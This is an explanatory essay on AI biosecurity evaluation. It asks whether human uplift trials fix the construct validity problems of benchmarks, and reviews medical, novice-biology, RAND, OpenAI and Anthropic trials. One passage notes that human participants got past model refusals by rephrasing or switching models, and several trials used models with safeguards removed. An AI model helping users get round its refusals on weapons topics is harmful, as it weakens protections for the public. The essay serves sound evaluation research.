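# Do human uplift trials escape the construct validity problems of proxy tests?

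## What is an uplift trial, and which doubt is it meant to answer?

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it. Researchers have run such trials on programming, legal work and medicine, but much of the interest in them comes from biosecurity, where people worry that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. AI companies have worded their safety commitments in terms of uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, meaning help they could not have got otherwise. Anthropic has pledged to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

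Most tests for dangerous capabilities have no human participants. Developers rely heavily on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which they score the model alone. Critics object that a benchmark score is only a proxy, something researchers measure in place of what they care about, and that it may be a poor one. Uplift trials are a common response to this criticism, but they also use proxies. Researchers cannot let participants build a weapon, so they grade a written plan or harmless laboratory work instead. Whether uplift trials answer the criticism depends on what the critics doubt.

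### From a benchmark score to an attack

Anyone who treats a high benchmark score as a sign of danger is making several inferences in a row. The score has to reflect real knowledge or skill in the model. That skill has to reach a person who may not know what to ask. The person has to turn advice into work at a laboratory bench, get hold of equipment and materials without attracting notice, and finally produce and release something that causes harm. In simplified form, the probability of the whole is a product:

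P(attack) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of getting past one step, given success at the steps before it. Five steps at 80 per cent each give an overall probability of about 33 per cent. If one of the five drops to 1 per cent, the overall probability falls to about 0.4 per cent, and it cannot rise above 1 per cent however much a model helps with the other four. A benchmark usually provides evidence about one or two of these probabilities, and analysts have to guess the rest.

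Critics have found fault at nearly every step, and some doubt the score itself. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) thought that many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, resembled a science quiz. They also criticised ProtocolQA, in which a model has to find errors that the test's designers planted in published laboratory protocols, because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. A survey of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), adds that models can solve some benchmarks built on genetic sequences from crude statistical features such as sequence length, without any biological understanding.

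Another weak point is how information gets from the model to the user. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that multiple-choice benchmarks often neglect how a system interacts with the people who use it. A model may be able to give the right answer, but the user may ask the wrong question or fail to recognise the answer among several bad ones.

Accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may also fail to predict performance in the laboratory, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Sceptics particularly emphasise tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people struggle to put into words. Some of it is physical skill that a person acquires only by doing the work. Infrastructure is another obstacle, because well-equipped virology laboratories are expensive and hard to set up unnoticed.

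Benchmark designers know about these gaps. One design principle of *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks for AI agents, is that each task should match a step on a pathway to harm, so that together the tasks support an estimate for the whole pathway. This covers more of the pathway, but an AI still performs the steps. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists "benchmark coverage and construct validity" among the limits of its chemical and biological tests, which cover knowledge and experimental design but omit other abilities an attacker might need.

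### Three kinds of validity

"Construct validity" is a term from the social sciences, closely related to internal and external validity. To see how they differ, suppose a town council wants to know whether cycling lessons make children safer riders. It randomly picks half the pupils in a school to take a course of lessons, then has all the pupils steer between cones in the playground.

Internal validity is how far the study shows that the lessons caused the difference in scores. The lottery helps because, if parents had chosen, the keener cyclists might have filled the course. Construct validity is how well the parts of the study match the ideas they are meant to represent. Steering between cones is a doubtful stand-in for "safe riding", which also takes judgement about traffic, and a single half-hour session would be a doubtful version of "lessons". External validity is how far the result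 holds for other people, settings and outcomes, such as adults or icy roads.

If the council drew the lots perfectly, it would have excellent evidence that lessons improve steering between cones, but it might still know little about safety. For this reason, Paskov and colleagues, who sort the problems of uplift trials under the same three headings, treat construct validity as a separate question that logically comes first. Researchers need to establish whether a measure captures what they intend before they turn to whether they have identified a cause.

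The term "construct validity" comes from psychological testing. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association set out what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. Construct validity was the committee's main innovation, and two of its members explained it at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). The paper describes the problem investigators face when they have no trustworthy criterion to check a test against. An employer can compare applicants' test scores with their later work, but a psychologist has no record of people's true proneness to anxiety to compare with their scores.

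Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the test is only used to predict palm sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures anxiety, the investigator has to look for evidence that distinguishes this explanation from others, such as that the test measures academic ambition. The anxiety explanation becomes more plausible if scores also rise with other people's ratings of tenseness and are unrelated to vocational aims. Cronbach and Meehl say this kind of work is necessary whenever investigators accept no criterion as entirely adequate.

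Experimenters later broadened the idea. In 1963 Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley had distinguished only internal and external validity. By 1979 Campbell and Thomas Cook were using construct validity for how well an experiment's treatment and outcome match the cause and effect they stand for. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, extended it to the participants and the setting. They describe construct validity as a problem of representation and external validity as a problem of extrapolation. Under the 1955 definition, a critic of an uplift trial can ask whether a graded plan is a good measure of dangerous ability. The critic can also ask, under the 2002 definition, whether student volunteers represent attackers and whether a control group with a search engine represents life without AI.

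In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to computing. One of their examples is software that selects patients for extra medical care by predicting what their care will cost. Cost is easy to observe, but patients with poor access to doctors incur lower costs than equally sick patients with good access, so the software underestimates how much care they need. Jacobs and Wallach also insist that construct validity is a matter of degree.

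AI ethics scholars then applied the idea to benchmarks. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, could not support researchers' claims about general vision or general language understanding. They call construct validity "an external validity issue", whereas the 2002 scheme treats the two as separate types of validity. Researchers have never used these labels uniformly, and Shadish and colleagues themselves urge writers to include a description whenever they use them.

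*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) later quantified the complaint, using 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles reviewed, 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

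In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests said to measure the same concept rank models in the same order. For safety concepts, the agreement was often weak. One popular measure of social bias agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Weak agreement means that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its content. It does not show which benchmark is flawed, or even that any is, since two tests may use different but defensible ideas of safety. Both studies cover benchmarks in general, so they give critics of biological weapons tests a reason for suspicion but no direct proof.

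### The parts of a trial

An uplift trial tries to estimate the effect of having an AI model, which no benchmark measures. Shadish and colleagues define an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to the same people, at the same time, without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the trial randomly assigns who gets the AI model and compares the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else, including traits that nobody recorded.

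The AI group works with the model, while the control group attempts the same task without it, usually with ordinary internet search. The researchers compare the groups on an outcome fixed in advance, such as a grade for a written answer or the number of people who complete a procedure. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed experts about 16 uplift studies the experts had run. Fifteen were randomised with at least an AI group and a control group, and six of the 16 dealt mainly with biology or biological risk. The studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

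Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a further condition in which the model attempts the task alone. Without it, researchers cannot distinguish a person who works productively with a model from one who copies out its answer. They also propose to report results as an uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody in the control group succeeds but somebody in the AI group does, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked.

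The ratio is easy to misread. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent gives the same ratio, 2, as a rise from 40 to 80 per cent, though the situations are very different. The maximum possible score also limits how high the ratio can go. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it placed "significant additional risk" at a ratio of 5, and people using only the internet scored 25 per cent. Ho and Berg calculated that the AI group would need 125 per cent to reach that threshold. Anthropic had not published the scale's range, so readers could not tell whether any group could score that high.

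The problem with proxies returns when researchers choose an outcome to measure. They want to know about successful attacks, but they may not try to produce one. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, commits its member states never to develop or produce biological weapons, and many states have made the ban part of their criminal law. Even if such an experiment were legal, it would be unethical, because success would create the danger under study and leave behind people who knew how to repeat it. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore tell researchers to use safe tasks that approximate the harmful one, but warn that performance on a proxy task does not always predict performance on the real one.

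A trial therefore records a surrogate outcome, a result that stands in for the attack. In a planning trial this is a graded written plan or answer, and in a laboratory trial it is hands-on work with harmless materials. Either way, the researchers lack an adequate criterion to check their measure against, which is the problem Cronbach and Meehl described. In their case, the law as well as the nature of an attack prevents them from obtaining such a criterion.

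### The call for physical trials

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, saying it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The next month Ho and Berg examined what eight AI developers had published about their tests for biological risk and asked whether the tests supported conclusions of this kind.

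Benchmarks made up roughly 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Models had already overtaken human experts on most of the public benchmarks and come close to full marks. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work that the non-profit SecureBio designed to draw on tacit knowledge. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored only 43.8 per cent, though expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

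Ho and Berg found these results hard to interpret. They explain that a model that does badly on such questions probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not add risk, because the later steps towards a weapon remain untested. Benchmarks were therefore more useful while models were weak. Other kinds of evaluation offered little help, since developers described them in too little detail for outsiders to judge. As far as the reviewers knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they had done any.

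The review considers two objections from people who doubt that language models matter much for bioweapons: that making such weapons depends on physical skill, and that it depends on access to laboratories. Ho and Berg did not fully accept either objection. They observed that expert virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a laboratory. Still, the existing tests could not answer the sceptics, and neither could planning trials, including those for Claude Opus 4 and Meta's Llama 3, because their participants produced text. Ho and Berg concluded that physical uplift studies were "likely needed". In the meantime, they thought Anthropic's caution was largely justified because the evidence was too weak to rule out the danger, but they denied that it strongly supported the claim that a model could enable an amateur to make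 a weapon.

Developers were already moving toward uplift trials, and the research group Active Site has since run a large laboratory trial. But Ho and Berg did not expect such trials to settle the question. A trial could overstate uplift if its task were too simple, or if it gave participants an equipped laboratory that a real attacker would first have to obtain. It could understate uplift if it ended after a few weeks, since a determined group might persist for much longer.

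This leaves two answers to the critics of benchmarks. The hopeful one is that human trials settle the objection, because researchers observe what people do with a model and measure it against a comparison group, instead of guessing what people could do. Laboratory trials also include the manual work that sceptics found missing from benchmarks. The more guarded answer is that a trial is a closer proxy for an attack but still a proxy, so somebody has to argue from a graded plan or a harmless experiment to a weapon. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said of a cybersecurity trial that if the task is not realistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

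## What does testing people fix that testing the model alone cannot?

The companies' commitments concern how much more people could do with a model than with the tools they already have, but a benchmark score describes only the model. Uplift trials address this by recording what people achieve with and without AI.

Using people as testers does not solve this problem by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues note that evaluators usually have people judge a model's output. For example, Google asked specialists whether versions of its Gemini model could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into producing harmful content, and they usually stop once it does. They rarely check whether anyone could act on the content or find the same material through a web search.

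### What users lose

Medicine is a good field for measuring the gap between a model and its users, because doctors can supply the right answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, tested whether chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) help people work out what is wrong with them and where to seek care. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario suggested, and their combined lists became the answer key.

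Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups were each given a different chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

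When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average, and the best course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and the best course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. They chose a course of action about as well as the control group but were worse at identifying conditions. The control group's odds of identifying a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high. Anyone who tested only the models would have expected a large benefit, but the trial found none.

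The transcripts show where information was lost between users and chatbots. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. A relevant condition came up in 65.7 to 73.2 per cent of conversations, depending on the chatbot, well below what the models managed alone. Users then had to choose among an average of 2.21 suggestions per conversation, about a third of them correct. The conditions in their final answers were correct 38.7 per cent of the time, so they were barely able to pick out the good suggestions. Together with the final results, these rates imply that a correct suggestion reached the user's answer about half the time at best.

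The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and found that the models' scores had little relationship to users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the benchmark while its users scored below 20 per cent. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients found a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios.

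The trial's figures do not carry over to biological weapons. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, though they were unsure whether users would benefit. The participants were paid £2.25 and were reading about an illness they did not have, and someone set on making a weapon would presumably try harder. But the trial shows that the gap between how a model performs alone and how people perform with its help can be wide enough to reverse a conclusion, and that neither an exam nor a simulation is sure to reveal it.

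### Novices with several models and plenty of time

In other circumstances, users gain a great deal. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices several models at once and hours to use them. ("Dual-use" knowledge can be used for good or harm, and "in silico" means on a computer.) SecureBio collaborated on the study with Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests. The study used eight existing sets of biology questions and tasks, most of them benchmarks on which researchers had already scored models.

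Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds such as film or English literature, answered six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program but were new to complex biological experiments, attempted longer coding tasks from the other two sets, typically one task each. Participants had up to an hour and a half per question on four of the sets, between four and six hours on three others, and 13 hours for the longest task. They worked either with AI models available in 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, or with the ordinary internet and no AI.

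Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of accuracies. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so the uplift ratio is roughly 17 ÷ 5, or 3.4. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's:

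(0.17 ÷ 0.83) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 3.9

Rounding in the two percentages can explain the difference between 3.9 and 4.16. The gain is large by either figure, but the novices with AI still got more than 80% of answers wrong.

On some tests they did considerably better than that. On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's written test of tacit knowledge, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without. On a similar test on handling human pathogens, they scored 41.3 per cent with AI and 10.4 per cent without. With AI, they beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, including these two. However, the comparison was uneven, because the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90.

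The novices often did worse than the models alone. On a test of molecular biology techniques they scored 25.3 per cent with AI, against 49.2 per cent for the models by themselves. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 42.2 and 60.5 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a second ratio for this comparison, which they call synergy:

S = performance of people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone

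A value above 1 means a person and model together do better than either alone. S is about 0.5 for the molecular biology test and 0.7 for LAB-Bench, so people can gain a lot from a model and still leave much of its ability unused.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was the clearest exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online, and the researchers cut short that part of the data collection.

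People can also get round obstacles that stop a model in an automated test. When the researchers ran models alone on the longest task, two of the four refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or try another model. An automated analysis of participants' written responses found that 89.6 per cent of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty overcoming the models' safeguards. Users can therefore get more from a model than an automated test does, as well as less, so analysts cannot correct a benchmark score by applying a fixed discount.

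The evidence that AI caused the gains is uneven. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 programmers to work with or without AI, but the ten other participants alternated between the two conditions from question to question. Alternating has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, but participants may know which condition comes next, and may use what they learned from a model on a question they have to answer without one. Six of the eight test sets depend on these ten people.

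A more basic limitation is that the outcome was still a benchmark score, even though people answered the questions with the model's help. LAB-Bench includes ProtocolQA, the questions about planted errors that Ho and Berg criticised, and any doubt about what such questions measure applies equally when a human submits the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that how their results translate to physical laboratories is an open question, yet they also infer that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Higher scores on a written test support that inference only if the test captures tacit knowledge.

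### The value of a comparison group

The longest task in the same study, a virology design problem, shows why a comparison group matters. Participants with AI scored 53.4 per cent and those without scored 58.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the problem was based on. They suspect this removed most of the advantage of having AI, since nobody had to search for the key source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result calls for some caution. Testing the model alone would give the same score whether or not people already had the paper, so only a comparison group can show that the model adds little when they do.

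Giving the control group internet access also addresses part of Ho and Berg's complaint about ProtocolQA, that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. If looking things up is enough, the control group will score well and the measured uplift will be smaller.

Comparison groups can settle disagreements about people's abilities as well as models'. A researcher who worked on Active Site's laboratory trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that experts had disagreed sharply about how much novices could do in a laboratory without AI. The trial supplied a baseline that will help policymakers interpret a larger effect if a later trial finds one.

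Uplift is relative to the tools the control group has. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues gave the example of studies of Copilot, an AI coding assistant that arrived when programmers already had code-completion software. The claim that a model "gives uplift" is incomplete without a description of what the model replaces.

### What random assignment secures

Suppose that Y is a participant's result in a trial, such as the share of questions answered correctly. The trial estimates

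E[Y | AI] − E[Y | control]

where E[Y | AI] is the average result to expect from people who receive AI access, and E[Y | control] is the average to expect from people who do not. Because a lottery decides who gets access, researchers can attribute this difference to the access itself, allowing for chance.

The groups also have to stay separate during the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that control participants may use commercial chatbots after hours or come across AI-written text through an ordinary search engine. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with drug trials, where control participants would struggle to obtain the drug. Zhang and colleagues told their control participants to use a search setting that hides Google's AI summaries, and they logged all use of the models on their own platform, but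 they could not rule out use elsewhere. Researchers also cannot hide the chatbot from the people using it, so part of any effect may come from what participants expect AI to do for them.

Good design can reduce these problems, and a trial that does so provides strong evidence of causation. But random assignment works in the same way whatever outcome Y the researchers measure, whether exam marks or typing speed. Zhang and colleagues found, for example, that access to AI made participants' answers about 38 words longer. Nobody would treat longer answers as a sign of danger, however carefully the researchers had formed the groups. If accuracy on biology questions is a better sign, the reason must lie in the questions and how they relate to real attacks, because random assignment works equally well with either measure.

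A simple model makes the gap explicit. Let D be a person's real ability to cause harm, and suppose that

D = aY + R

where a is the amount that each point of Y contributes to that ability, and R covers everything Y misses, such as manual skill, equipment and secrecy. Writing Δ for the average difference between the AI group and the control group gives

ΔD = aΔY + ΔR

The trial estimates ΔY, but not a or ΔR. The value of a could be close to zero if people who answer questions well still fail at the laboratory bench. Random assignment makes R equal in the two groups at the start, but AI may then change it, perhaps by helping with a practical problem that the test did not include or by making people careless. AI could therefore add little danger even if ΔY is large, or considerable danger even if ΔY is zero.

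*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for designing and judging such trials, describes a well-identified effect on a poorly chosen outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question". It treats the types of validity as separate requirements, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. It also proposes a template for stating results that requires researchers to name the population, the task, the form of AI access, the comparison, the outcome and the period. The medical trial's result fits this template easily. Among UK adults reading written scenarios in autumn 2024, access to one of three chatbots reduced the chance of naming a relevant condition, compared with people's usual sources. In a biosecurity trial, the outcome would be "accuracy on virology questions" or "grade for a written plan". Researchers who instead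 gave the outcome as "ability to make a weapon" would need evidence from outside the experiment.

AI access can change what a score measures. Without AI, a correct answer to a hard biology question suggests that the participant found and understood the relevant material. With AI, it may mean only that they copied the model's answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 80.5 per cent of participants with AI asked for direct answers to key questions. The framework warns that a measure that is valid in one group may not be equivalent in the other. This hardly matters if copying would work just as well for an attacker, but it matters much more if the real task requires someone to notice at the bench that a procedure is going wrong.

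Trials nevertheless fix part of the construct validity problem, in Shadish, Cook and Campbell's broad sense of the term, because they include a person, a treatment and a comparison. But their outcome measures have the same problems as benchmarks. The table applies this distinction to the main objections to benchmarks, assuming a randomised and well-run trial.

| Objection to benchmarks | Status after a trial | Reason |
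|---|---|---|
| The score ignores the person using the model | Answered | Researchers record what people achieve, including the effects of bad questions and missed advice |
| The score does not show what people could do without AI | Answered | The control group provides the comparison, as long as it stays away from AI |
| A high score does not show that access would improve anyone's performance | Answered | Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in the measured outcome to access |
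| Refusals or poor prompting may hide what a model can do | Partly answered | People can rephrase questions and switch models, but novices often get less from a model than it can give |
| An attacker could simply look up the answer | Partly answered | A control group with internet access shows how far searching gets people on the chosen task |
| Success on paper may not predict success in a laboratory | Partly answered | Laboratory trials include manual work, but trials with written outcomes do not |
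| Questions may reward trivia or shortcuts | Untouched if the trial reuses the questions | A human participant does not change what a question tests |
| The test covers only a few of the steps to an attack | Untouched | Random assignment adds no information about steps that the task omits |
| Nobody can check the score against real attacks | Untouched | The same legal and ethical limits apply to trials |

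## What do trials that grade written plans measure?

A planning trial is cheaper and quicker to run than a laboratory trial, because participants need only a computer and some time.

### From a scenario to a score

Researchers give participants a scenario with a role and a goal. For example, participants might imagine that they belong to an extremist group and work out how it could obtain a biological weapon. The researchers set a time limit, from a few hours to several weeks, and decide which tools each group may use. The AI group often gets a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals do not lower its scores.

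Each participant or team then writes a plan. Specialists mark it against a rubric, a marking scheme that lists what a good plan should contain and how much each item is worth. For a rubric with n items, the score is typically a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is how well the plan handles the first item, from 0 to 1, and w₁ is that item's share of the total marks.

The rubric's designers decide which steps matter, how much, and what counts as getting each one right. They can draw on published science and the experience of people who work in biodefence, but not on a record of which plans succeed.

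### Two trials from early 2024

In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the research institute RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. In their trial, three-person teams played hostile groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in one of four scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two unnamed chatbots from 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on the team's plan. Experts then rated each plan's viability from 1 to 9.

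RAND found no statistically significant difference between the plan scores of teams with and without a chatbot. Plans generally scored near the bottom of the scale whichever tools the teams had. The chatbots may have been of little use, or the task may have been so hard that useful help barely affected the scores.

In the same month, Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants. Half had biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned members of each half to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Participants answered separate questions on five stages of creating a biological threat instead of writing one long plan. Specialists marked the answers out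 of 10 on several measures, including accuracy and completeness.

Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI called this at most a mild uplift and found none of these differences statistically significant, though critics disputed its choice of test. OpenAI also noticed that people with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant details. Because participants answered each stage separately, the marks could not measure whether anyone could fit the stages together.

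### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Sixteen months later, a trial with fewer people produced a much larger effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the trial. A system card is the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic hired outside participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply workers for AI projects. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, with extended thinking and research tools. Participants could use any software but received no advice on how to use it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

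The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic put the uplift ratios at 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 under the rubric that Deloitte had since updated. The figure for Sonnet 4 may be too low, because its group used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

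Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or below meant acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 or above meant significantly higher risk. With a control score of 25 per cent, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 per cent, seven points above the Opus 4 group's. A ratio of 5 corresponds to 125 per cent, the seemingly impossible score that Ho and Berg pointed out.

Anthropic also gave an alternative to the upper threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, the trial found 0.38, and this threshold was also impossible to reach, because a control score of 25 per cent limits the difference to 0.75. If it means the AI group's own score, 80 per cent would have been enough. The model appears much closer to Anthropic's danger level on the second reading.

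The ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the risk. With such small groups, chance could easily have moved the ratio across the threshold. Every participant's plan also had critical failures, including the plans of people who had used Opus 4. The same results therefore support saying both that the model more than doubled people's scores and that nobody who used it produced a sound plan.

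Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios", which also involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. It still adopted a similar threshold, to be conservative. The threshold is conservative if models improve written plans more than real attempts, because a ratio of 2.8 on paper would then correspond to a smaller increase in real ability. But Anthropic said elsewhere in the card that it was unsure how uplift on an evaluation translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

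### Anthropic's trials in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a planning trial that counted errors more strictly. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA, a difficult procedure that scientists had already published. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without safeguards. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates", each representing an error that would by itself guarantee failure.

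People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. People with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Participants in an earlier trial had averaged 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.6 appeared less helpful than its predecessor. However, the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and Anthropic warned that different conditions might explain some of the differences. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best ones had two critical failures.

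In a second trial for the same card, ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to plan how to create a catastrophic biological agent with help from Mythos Preview. Several outside experts graded each plan independently. Anthropic would have considered even one plan significant if the model had substantially improved it, it was credible enough to carry out, and the trial's results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no group that worked without AI. "Uplift" here means the graders' opinion of how much the model contributed, whereas in the protocol trial it means a measured difference between groups.

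In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reported two more trials. In the first, five teams wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Each team had a biologist, a specialist in operations and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps when examined closely. In the second trial, on chemical weapons, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group but gives no scores.

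The June card also includes an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a strategy. Two of the three generalist teams outscored every specialist team, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams used the model, so the exercise does not show how large that advantage would have been without it.

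In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported red-teaming and a repeat of the crop exercise, but no results from a separate uplift trial. Anthropic says in the card that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, but does not say whether this applied to Mythos 5.1. The crop exercise had only five teams this time, and the specialists scored slightly higher than the generalists. The graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a submission.

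The November card for Mythos 5.2 contains another human exercise. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its results for two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for submissions written with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario, and 14 of 16 in the second, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next threshold but wanted to know what number would count as crossing it.

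Estimates of working days saved are easy to understand, but without a control group they are only guesses about what people could do unaided. The participants' own estimates may be no better, since none of them had tried the task without the model.

### How the rubric shapes the result

Models help more with some parts of a plan than with others. When biodefence specialists questioned Opus 4 in 2025, they found its answers more accurate and complete in some areas, but it still performed poorly on other key parts of the pathway. The result of a trial therefore depends on how many marks the rubric gives to the parts where the model is strong.

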